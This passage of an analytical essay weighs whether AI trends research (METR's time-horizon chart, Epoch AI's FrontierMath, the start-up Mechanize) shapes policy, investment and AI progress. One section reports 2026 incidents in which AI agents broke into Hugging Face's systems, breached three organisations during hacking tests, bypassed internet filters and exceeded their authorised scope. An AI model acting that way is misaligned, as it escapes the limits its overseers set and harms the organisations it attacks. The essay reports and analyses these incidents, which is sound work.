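As the last two rows show, the strongest predictor of adoption by far was whether the department already sent the letter. A department that sent one every month could paste in the better wording. When the letter was new, someone had to find the staff and make it part of the routine, and usually nobody did. Of the 15 officials who said they remembered the results, 14 recalled them correctly, so the problem wasn't that they had forgotten the evidence. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, many said leaders making it a priority. Stronger evidence was among the least helpful options. The cities got about a third of the improvement they could have had.

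The gap between existing and new letters isn't an experimental result, because nobody randomly assigned trials to either group. The gap remained when the economists compared departments within the same city, and it also appeared for emails, which cost almost nothing to send. But only 21 trials used existing letters, and the cities had all volunteered to work with behavioural scientists, so they may have been more open to evidence than most.

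None of these studies involved AI, and the evidence they tested was that a particular action works. Trend data is probably harder to act on, because someone who learns that training compute grows fivefold a year still has to work out what to do, while someone who learns that reminder letters raise revenue can simply send them. On the other hand, the higher stakes of AI might get leaders' attention. If the American result applies to AI, analysts will have more influence on a decision that officials already make regularly, such as California's annual review of the definitions in SB 53, than on one that isn't yet on the agenda.

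### Why OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026

AI developers' decisions affect AI risk more than most of what city departments do. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work despite intense competition, and their reasons give some idea of which evidence influences them.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated or likely trigger | Kind of evidence |
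|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, early August | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra that lacked stronger controls | The model's possible hacking ability | Assessment of one model |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking evaluations and riskier kinds of training | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Incident |
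| OpenAI, September | Most other work with tool use on its most capable models | Agents getting round restrictions | Incident |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model's failure to stay within its authorised scope | Tests of one model |

In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, also stayed on hold until 28 August.

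Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) covers Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July. A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some training for several weeks. The breaches are the likely reason, though other incidents in the industry may have contributed.

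News agencies disagree about which incident set off OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

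Two of the decisions followed from what OpenAI learned about a particular model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk level in its safety framework. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed the tests. The categories overlap a little, because OpenAI assessed the first model within weeks of the Hugging Face attack and may have been more cautious as a result.

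None of these accounts cites a trend line as the trigger for a decision, which isn't very surprising. An incident involves a known system, embarrasses a known company and suggests something to switch off, and a failed test shows a developer which model to hold back. A chart showing that hacking ability doubles every few months doesn't identify a particular model or a day on which to stop. Each company can also easily regard an industry-wide trend as someone else's responsibility.

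Five decisions at two companies in about two months are a small sample, and incidents are the natural trigger for a pause. Trend data would be more likely to affect how many security staff a company hires or when it starts building a new safeguard, but companies seldom announce those choices. They also choose which reasons to publish. After a public hacking scandal, a company would probably give the scandal as its reason for acting, even if its leaders had been worrying about the trend for months.

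There are also signs of conceptual use. OpenAI defined its highest risk level for hacking before it had a model that might reach it, which makes sense only if somebody expected abilities to keep growing. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a claim about a trend in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. Anthropic committed to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. But this followed a summer of hacking incidents, and nobody outside the companies can tell how much the trends and the incidents each contributed.

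Data comparing AI developers' progress could even make a pause less likely. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Under that policy, data showing a rival close behind would give Anthropic a reason to continue.

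An analyst who wants to influence developers directly would therefore probably do better to test particular models or investigate incidents than to refine a general trend. METR's staff can do all of these, and OpenAI let them examine the Hugging Face attack within weeks. A trend line is most likely to prompt action when a company has agreed in advance what it will do if the trend reaches a given level. Anthropic's threshold of two years of progress in one comes closest to this. If Anthropic brings its extra protections forward because of METR's November finding, that will be clear public evidence that a trend measurement changed what a leading developer does.

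## Does trends research mainly feed investor enthusiasm?

Investors study some AI trend charts closely, but AI companies rarely cite a trend line when they pause work. If the main effect of trends research is to draw more money into AI, anyone who funds it to reduce risk is making a mistake. METR's time-horizon chart is the best test of this objection because it is the field's most famous chart.

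In April 2026 a New York Times journalist visited METR and described an obsession with the chart among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. The article, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted, says it is perhaps "only a slight exaggeration" that the chart is holding up the global stock market. It attributes this claim to unnamed people and doesn't name any investor who bought or sold something because of the chart.

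### How METR builds the chart

The first version, published in March 2025, used 170 tasks that took people anywhere from one second to about 30 hours. Contractors attempted most of the longer ones with the same instructions as the AI models, and METR's staff took the geometric mean of their successful times. Each model now gets six attempts at every task. If $h$ is the model's time horizon, the fitted chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ is

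$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when $t$ equals $h$. If $\beta$ is 1, it reaches 80% only when $t$ is a quarter of $h$, so a model with a time horizon of 12 hours would be 80% reliable only on three-hour tasks.

The fitted curve smooths over a lot of variation. When METR rated GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

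On a logarithmic scale, the seven-month doubling since 2019 is close to a straight line. If the line continued, AI would be able to do tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Newer models have risen faster than that, as these estimates collected by Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, show:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
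| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR needs both tasks a model completes and tasks it fails in order to locate the model's limit, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee thinks the chart did a lot to create an impression of accelerating progress in early 2026, although nobody could tell whether the acceleration was real or a statistical accident.

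METR had already tried to fix this in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But the larger task set soon wasn't enough. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart on 8 May, it also added its warning about readings above 16 hours.

November's update used longer tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It also tested judgement, and an investor who saw only the rising line would miss those results. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

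### Whether the slope survives the criticism

If the chart exaggerates progress, it could attract money that accurate data wouldn't. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that it does exaggerate progress, mainly because of how METR measured the human times. The 97 tasks in the middle of the range had 286 successful human attempts in total, about three each. METR recruited the contractors mostly through its employees' professional network, so Witkin objects to saying the results show how long tasks take "humans".

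METR also paid the contractors $50 to $100 an hour, which rewarded slow work. It offered bonuses for success and for the fastest time, but Witkin thinks most contractors had little chance of the speed bonus. The hourly pay matters less if contractors who finished early could start another paid task. METR's own comparison is more worrying. Its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors on real problems from METR's code, which the contractors had never seen before.

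Developers may also have accidentally trained some models on the answers, since about a third of the tasks in the collection METR drew from had public solutions. Witkin adds that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which were more like real work.

METR's researchers acknowledge many of these problems. One of the chart's main authors wrote a list of limitations for METR, which includes the following:

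- Time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software.
- METR can grade its tasks automatically, and developers train their models on tasks of just this kind.
- Some jobs need a success rate above 98%, which a 50% time horizon can't establish.
- Doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI can take over.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that noise in the human completion times may have inflated the leading models' 50% time horizons. One correction would cut them by about 30%, but the right reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

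The usual defence is that the slope of the trend matters more than its level. If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is ten times too high, every time horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. AI would then reach a given time horizon $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings later than estimated. That is 23 months if time horizons double every seven months, and 13 months if they double every four.

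Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't equal. A specialist can't do a ten-second task much faster than a contractor, but she might do a ten-hour task in two hours. Correcting for this would reduce the time estimates for long tasks more than for short ones, making the line less steep.

He is right about the direction, but the effect would have to be very large to remove the trend. Suppose METR's times are accurate for one-minute tasks and five times too long for ten-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. The doubling time would then be

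$$7 \times \frac{\ln 600}{\ln 120} \approx 9.4 \text{ months}$$

instead of seven (ten hours is 600 minutes, and a fifth of that is 120). Even if the ten-hour tasks were off by a factor of 18, it would be about 13 months, and progress would still be exponential.

The slope over a short period is much less certain. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for leading models in 2025. Their topics were public, so a developer could have trained for them, even unintentionally. METR's list of limitations also mentions a colleague's concern that the human times for most of the longest tasks are estimates, which could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration since 2024 in several other measures, though it cautions that performance may not have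 improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The chart is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on software tasks but poor evidence of how much real work AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. The agents' 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own research was therefore probably a few hours, although METR had put a leading model's at about 16 hours in May. The two estimates involve different tasks and models, but Naam sees the same gap in Google's data.

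Investors can easily miss that distinction. In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, Thompson (2026) argues that a measure loses precision as it becomes a meme. The first myth Thompson lists is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. After the May reading, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people on social media were ignoring the 50% success rate and assuming that the doubling would continue indefinitely.

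### From a chart to more computing power

The chart raises AI risk through investors only if it makes them more enthusiastic, their enthusiasm brings in more capital, the capital buys more computing power, and the computing power brings dangerous capabilities sooner, leaving less time to prepare.

The first step is open to question, because a rational investor can't expect an honest measurement to make her more optimistic. If one possible result would raise her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 50% to 70%, another must lower it. If METR had found that progress was slowing, its chart would have discouraged investment.

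In practice, the effect may be less balanced. People share exciting charts more than dull ones, and some investors mistake a result about software tasks for one about whole jobs. A clear trend could also attract cautious investors by reducing their uncertainty, even if their average expectation stayed the same. Progress turned out to be fast, so accurate data probably encouraged some investment, though nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

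Enthusiasm doesn't always bring companies more capital either. When one investor buys shares from another, the company receives nothing. Companies get money for data centres when they issue new shares, borrow or raise private funding, which is easier when investors are optimistic. For example, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. But if chip factories are already running at full capacity, more money will mostly raise the price of chips until someone builds more factories.

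At the last step, more computing power usually leads to better models, but it isn't the only cause of faster progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR studied Anthropic and was confident that the acceleration it found there didn't come from faster growth in training compute.

Capital could still have contributed, because research done with AI costs money too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, and the top tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth. A company with less money would have to ration its researchers' use of agents.

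A simple calculation gives a sense of the size of the whole effect. Newly added AI computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the chart permanently raised the amount that companies add by 1%, they would reach any given amount earlier by

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 1.01}{\ln 2.5} \approx 4 \text{ days}$$

A 10% increase would bring it forward by about 38 days. Five weeks could matter to people who are short of time to make AI safe. But companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, so the chart would have to be responsible for tens of billions of that to have this effect. The calculation also assumes that capabilities keep pace exactly with compute, which probably overstates the harm. It would understate the harm if the chart raised the growth rate of investment, since the effect would then compound every year.

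### What investors already know

A chart's effect on investment depends on what investors would believe without it. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026. The company told investors to expect over $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Anthropic had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

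Revenue growth of more than twelvefold in a year is a much more direct reason to invest than a model's score on software tasks. It shows that customers will pay, and investors putting in billions can ask to see the accounts. Investors can also extrapolate revenue without METR's research. For example, Marcus cites a forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion of revenue in 2030, which was based on the company's growth rather than its models' time horizons.

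The chart gives investors more evidence about whether next year's models will be better, which revenue doesn't directly show. It probably had more influence in 2025, when AI companies had less revenue. Marcus noted that year in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the chart had already reached the Financial Times. By 2026, investors who doubted AI had many other reasons to reconsider.

A new time-horizon measurement may also shift money between AI companies more than it increases total investment. Axios expected most institutional investors to buy shares in all the large AI companies, though it thought momentum would have a small effect. A fund that owns all of them has little reason to care which company's models have the longest time horizon.

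An event study could test for an effect on share prices. Economists estimate how a stock normally moves with the market, then check whether it did anything unusual when the news came out:

$$\text{abnormal return} = R_{\text{stock}} - (a + b \times R_{\text{market}})$$

Here $R$ is the return over a short period, and $a$ and $b$ come from the stock's past behaviour. To show that the chart matters, researchers would have to find that AI stocks rose when METR published a surprisingly high reading and fell after a surprisingly low one. They would need a record of what investors expected beforehand, since prices should already reflect any reading that everyone expected.

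They would also need days without other big news. November's update would be a poor choice because it came within days of Anthropic's stock-market debut and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both described in Zvi's *AI #195*. The market then fell so far that President Trump intervened to reinstate Huang, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

METR's correction of a statistical mistake in its chart on 3 March 2026 might be a better test, though still a weak one. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than 14 hours when METR announced it in February, and 12 by April. The correction didn't change what any AI model could do, so any investor reaction would have been to the chart itself. But the correction was small and the estimate's uncertainty interval was wide, so a sensible investor should hardly have reacted, and a lack of reaction would be little evidence about the effect of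 the original chart.

Small samples are another obstacle. METR's log lists 15 dates on which it added new models between March 2025 and May 2026. If a stock's abnormal return varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, the average over 15 dates has a standard error of about half a point. Researchers would struggle to detect an average effect below 1%, although 1% of a company worth $4 trillion is $40 billion. If they did find an effect, they would still have to show that the company raised more money and bought more computing power as a result.

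### Epoch's clients and the question it faced in 2022

Investors have also bought trends research directly. Epoch AI lists a 2025 project on trends in scaling reinforcement learning for Sequoia Capital's investment arm Sequoia Capital Global Equities. It also lists consultations in 2025 and 2026 for AIA Labs, part of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Sequoia Capital later helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion funding round. That doesn't show that Epoch's work contributed to the investment, since a study of scaling trends can make an investor more cautious or more optimistic.

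Epoch says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and spends any profit mainly on public research. It also prefers projects with public results. A paid project could therefore be worthwhile for reducing risk if it funds data for regulators and the investor would otherwise have hired someone else. It's less worthwhile if the investor gets private advice that gives it the confidence to invest more in AI companies.

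Epoch also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio, reasoning that it will then have more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This gives it a financial interest in investors' enthusiasm. But donations should affect its budget much more, at least after October 2026, when Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million.

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner extrapolated past growth in training compute and software efficiency to argue that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He then founded a fund of the same name to invest in AI. In January 2025 he gave Epoch $200,000 to pilot a new benchmark.

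His case shows that trend data can support an investment strategy, but the essay also used the same extrapolation to warn that AI companies needed much tighter security. He probably didn't need precise data for either purpose, since anyone who knew roughly how much bigger each generation of models was could have made a similar extrapolation.

Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has been answering this objection since the organisation launched in 2022. Someone asked publicly how Epoch decided what to publish, since its work might get people excited about building larger models. The Economist had just used Epoch's data in an article called "The blessings of scale". Sevilla replied that talking about scaling was unlikely to make the major companies invest much more, because they already had huge incentives to invest.

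He also said that Epoch had dropped projects or removed information at least three times, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic, but that three longer internal discussions about particular publications had led to no substantial changes. He thought the AI safety community had become too reluctant to discuss such things openly.

His answer is convincing about companies such as Google, which could study scaling with their own models. It is less convincing about outside investors and governments, who knew much less in 2022. ChatGPT hadn't come out yet, and an article in The Economist could have introduced some of them to the idea that larger models reliably get better. Today the answer is convincing about most investors too, because so much money is already at stake and so much other evidence is public.

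### Results that dampen enthusiasm

METR has also published some of the best-known evidence against the usefulness of AI. In 2025 it ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers couldn't explain the result.

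The developers were 19% slower with AI, although they thought it had made them about 20% faster. Critics of AI cited the trial as proof that enthusiasm about AI coding was mostly hype. That also read too much into the trial, which covered a small group of experts working on familiar code with early-2025 tools. In a February 2026 follow-up, METR estimated that AI now probably made developers about 20% faster.

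The trial is consistent with the chart, because a model can complete an isolated task that would take a newcomer an hour and still slow down an expert, who already knows the code and has to check the model's work. But an investor estimating how much companies will pay for coding tools would learn more from the trial, because it measured whether the tools save time in real work.

METR's "expenditure horizon" also gave modest results. It is the budget below which AI gets more improvement for the money than human researchers do. METR measured it on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates between $0 and $3,300 for six AI models. Two of them made no real progress, and the best, Opus 4.8, gained about 1.5%. However, METR considers the $2,500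 figure very uncertain, and the contestants had already made the training so fast that few easy improvements remained.

These results make it hard to accuse METR of promoting AI, but they don't settle how its work affects investors. A fund manager may see the time-horizon chart dozens of times and never hear of the expenditure horizon. METR can't control which results spread, but it could make the most popular one harder to misread, for instance by showing the 80% time horizon and the confidence interval as prominently as the 50% estimate. Someone who saw "5 to 66 hours" next to Opus 4.6 would still know that AI was improving quickly, but would have less reason to bet on a particular rate.

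## Does trends research speed up AI development?

Trends research could also bring dangerous AI closer in ways that don't involve investors. Developers might use the findings to build better models, or treat a researcher's benchmark as a target. Analysts might take their skills to companies that advance AI. Epoch AI's staff acknowledge that many of their projects "may help advance the state of the art in artificial intelligence", including their mathematics benchmark, their studies of bottlenecks and their work on scaling laws.

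### Findings that developers can use

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. Developers use these formulas to decide how to split a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more data. If the formula is wrong, they waste some of that computing power, so a published correction could save every developer a little.

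The saving can be converted into time. Fivefold yearly growth in training compute, combined with software that halves the compute needed every eight months, multiplies what developers can achieve by about 14 a year. If a correction lets developers get 5% more out of their computing, each later model arrives earlier by

$$365 \times \frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 14} \approx 7 \text{ days}$$

The real effect is probably much smaller. Large developers can fit scaling laws to their own unpublished training runs, and may already have a better formula. If they would otherwise have found the same correction six months later, only the models trained in those six months would arrive early.

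Bottleneck studies have a similar limit. If a company learns that electricity will run short before chips do, it can sign power contracts sooner, but a company spending billions on data centres already has people working on that. Outsiders such as utilities may learn more from these studies. Epoch wrote a joint report on AI's energy demand with EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. If utilities build power stations earlier because of such reports, that removes an obstacle to AI development, even though regulators and grid planners also need the forecast.

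Google DeepMind's use of the ECI method on its unreleased models is the clearest case of a developer using Epoch's research internally. If the results help the company choose between designs as well as decide when to run safety tests, Epoch's work is probably speeding up development there.

### FrontierMath

A benchmark can help developers by letting them check, as often as they like, whether a change improved a model. Epoch's best-known benchmark, FrontierMath, consists of several hundred original mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer can check that answer. Anyone who has the problems and answers can therefore run the test repeatedly without hiring mathematicians to mark it.

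Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark. OpenAI owns the problems and has their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

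Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems, up from a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI ran this test itself. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day but didn't yet say that OpenAI owned the problems.

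Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write FrontierMath's problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded it. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them not even to email each other about the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that brought the complaint to wide attention, argued that they should have been told their work might help advance AI before they agreed to do it. Commenters suspected that some contributors had thought they were building a warning system for dangerous AI.

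Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised in reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Staff had told some mathematicians that an AI company was paying, without naming it, and Epoch later stated that the contract had never prevented it from telling contributors this. The two accounts are consistent if the contract only barred Epoch from naming OpenAI. But in that case Epoch failed to tell all the contributors that an AI company was paying, the fact that mattered most to them, when it was free to do so.

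Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter urged him to get the promise in writing, while a mathematician who had contributed to FrontierMath doubted that anyone could check even a written one. Critics worried most that OpenAI could test dozens of small experimental models on the problems to learn which changes to keep, which the promise wouldn't prevent. If Epoch tested only finished models, OpenAI would learn only how good each one turned out to be. Commenters on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* call testing experimental models this way hill climbing and think it could plausibly help OpenAI build better systems faster.

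In June 2025 Epoch AI committed to owning its future benchmarks, giving AI companies equal access to them, telling every contributor who was paying, and naming the funders on release. These commitments didn't undo OpenAI's existing rights. OpenAI had also commissioned Tier 4, an extension of still harder problems, and received 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions. Epoch now lists its commissions publicly, including two FrontierMath projects for OpenAI in 2026, so outsiders can at least see the relationship.

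Tier 4 didn't stay hard for long. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of it in a standard run and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a score of 98% and described the benchmark as saturated. Part of the jump may come from corrections to the test. In June, Epoch had fixed 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed another 7, and models could previously have lost marks for correct answers to some of these.

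### Whether the benchmark hastened progress or recorded it

Rising scores don't settle this, because scores would also rise on a test that no developer used. The held-back solutions provide a better check. If OpenAI had trained its models on the answers, they should do better on the problems whose answers it has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* give the numbers:

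| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where only Epoch has them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5 Pro, all runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 | 5 of 20 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems that OpenAI couldn't have trained on. The gap is reversed on Tiers 1–3, but its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. So there is little sign that OpenAI's models memorised the answers.

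This check can't detect hill climbing, though. If OpenAI had used FrontierMath to find better training methods, its models would have improved on every problem, including those it had never seen. Someone at OpenAI has said that the company didn't use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. The dates make this plausible for o3, since mathematicians reportedly began writing the problems only about three months before its announcement. OpenAI had much longer to use them on later models.

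Comparing OpenAI with its competitors, which didn't have the problems, would be more informative. On some other mathematics test, a researcher could calculate

$$\text{effect} = (\text{OpenAI's later gain} - \text{its earlier gain}) - (\text{rivals' later gain} - \text{their earlier gain})$$

where "earlier" and "later" refer to equal periods before and after OpenAI received the problems. A positive result would suggest that FrontierMath helped, especially if OpenAI hadn't also pulled ahead in subjects such as biology. It wouldn't be proof, because OpenAI presumably commissioned a mathematics benchmark when it was already planning to work harder on mathematics. The company's internal records would be far better evidence, since they could show how often its researchers tested experimental models on FrontierMath and what they did next.

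Even a benchmark that OpenAI used every day might have made little difference, because OpenAI could have bought another one. One outsider estimated from Epoch's job adverts that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which is very little for OpenAI. In that case, Epoch sped up AI development only to the extent that its benchmark was better than the one OpenAI would have bought, or saved OpenAI time.

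One person who explained the case against FrontierMath in detail still thought it was beneficial, because informing the world probably mattered more than the acceleration. The critic he was talking to thought this view had less than a 15% chance of being right. Neither had any data on how OpenAI used the benchmark, so they mostly disagreed about how valuable public information is and how harmful it is to lose time.

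Epoch's newer benchmark avoids some of the original's flaws. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from a public website, so there was no answer key for a company to buy. Astra solved 3% of them. But models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, so any developer can repeatedly test and adjust its models to raise their scores. Equal access is fairer and removes the secrecy that hurt Epoch's reputation, but it could also lead more companies to optimize for the same benchmark.

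### From Epoch to Mechanize

In 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to found a start-up called Mechanize. (Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, says three employees left with Besiroglu, not two.) The founders announced that they wanted to enable "the full automation of the economy" and bring about the resulting abundance as soon as possible.

Mechanize sells training environments to leading AI companies. An environment simulates a piece of work, such as debugging an application, and grades the model's attempt. The AI company uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Developers are supposed to train on environments and not on benchmarks, but both need realistic tasks and a reliable way to grade them, so the founders' experience at Epoch was probably useful.

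*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent gains in capability to developers using more computing power for reinforcement learning. Mechanize was reportedly working with Anthropic by September 2025 (Dataconomy, *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents*, 2025).

Google then held talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). Google would license some of the startup's technology and hire many of its most talented staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google had completed the hiring deal by September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Besiroglu's LinkedIn profile showed that he had joined Google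 DeepMind in August.

At the reported price, Google valued Mechanize at about $43 million per employee. That makes it much harder to dismiss the worry about the company, as some people did in 2025, on the grounds that most ambitious start-ups fail. Still, the price reflects how much the team could help Google catch up with its competitors, which may be far more than it adds to the progress of AI as a whole. Other companies were doing similar work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta build their own environments, and Fortune (2026) reports that a start-up called Deeptune raised $43 million to simulate the work of accountants and customer-support staff, among others.

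Critics in the effective altruism community objected that money meant for AI safety had built the founders' skills and reputations. Coefficient Giving alone had given Epoch about $13.3 million by the end of March 2025. One commenter pointed out that Epoch had raised money in 2023 to last until September 2025, and asked whether it should return unspent grants if its views had changed since then. Others feared that people would stop talking openly to forecasters who might use what they heard to start an AI company.

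The founders think they are doing good. Barnett argues that faster AI will bring large medical and economic benefits to people alive today, without predictably causing enough long-term harm to outweigh them. He also thinks AI is unlikely to set off a runaway cycle of software improvement by automating programming. Erdil has argued that companies can shape an AI system's preferences much more directly than a human employee's, since they can only select employees whose preferences already suit them.

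One critic replied that safety becomes more important as AI takes over more work. People usually gain more by trading with each other than by taking each other's property by force. If human labour became worthless while people still owned land and capital, powerful AI systems would have less reason to trade with them and more reason to take what they own. On this view, automating the economy before anyone can reliably control AI's goals is dangerous even if the change takes decades.

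### The dispute over hiring for shared values

Another of Epoch's co-founders, Marius Hobbhahn, left to create Apollo Research. It works on AI safety, including scheming, in which an AI system hides what it is trying to do. Donors who blame Epoch for training Mechanize's founders should also give it credit for Hobbhahn. Both the blame and the credit depend on what these people would have done if Epoch hadn't existed. Hobbhahn might have gone into safety research anyway, and Besiroglu might have joined an AI company sooner.

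Sevilla says that starting companies isn't Epoch's purpose, but that it is natural for staff with different beliefs to move on. Epoch may negotiate a fair price with former employees who want to make money from work they did there. Sevilla has also said that he co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and that he became more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* relied heavily on Epoch's work, and Sevilla disagrees with both.

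Epoch's defenders say it never promised to follow a safety agenda, only to find out what was happening in AI. Its critics reply that it advertised jobs and asked for donations on a forum for effective altruists without any disclaimer, so readers could reasonably assume it shared their concerns. Both sides have a point. Donors got the data they paid for, but some of them probably wouldn't have paid for Mechanize's founders to gain their expertise.

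The argument against hiring only people who share those concerns is stronger than the argument about promises. A forecasting group that requires its staff to believe in short timelines and high risk will tend to find both, and outsiders will have good reason to ignore it. An Epoch employee warned that hiring this way would create an intellectual bubble. Sceptical staff also make the group's alarming findings more believable.

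One proposed compromise is to let researchers believe what they like but ask them not to start companies that speed up AI. A non-compete agreement would be hard to enforce in many places. An informal rule would deter the people who disagree most, which brings back some of the bias. A broader rule, against using what you learned at an organisation in ways it wouldn't like, would also have prohibited former OpenAI employees from warning the public about OpenAI.

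Others thought the mistake was the choice of projects. Testing whether AI can do office work on a computer builds more of the skills a company like Mechanize needs than counting chips does. Epoch could avoid some projects that mainly help developers, and it wouldn't have to ask anyone what they believe. This wouldn't have been simple either, because Besiroglu had helped lead the organisation from the start.

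### Days lost against decisions improved

The size of the problem depends on how much sooner AI arrives, how much each lost day matters and how much the research improves decisions:

$$\text{change in risk} = \text{days of acceleration} \times \text{risk added per day} - \text{risk removed by better decisions}$$

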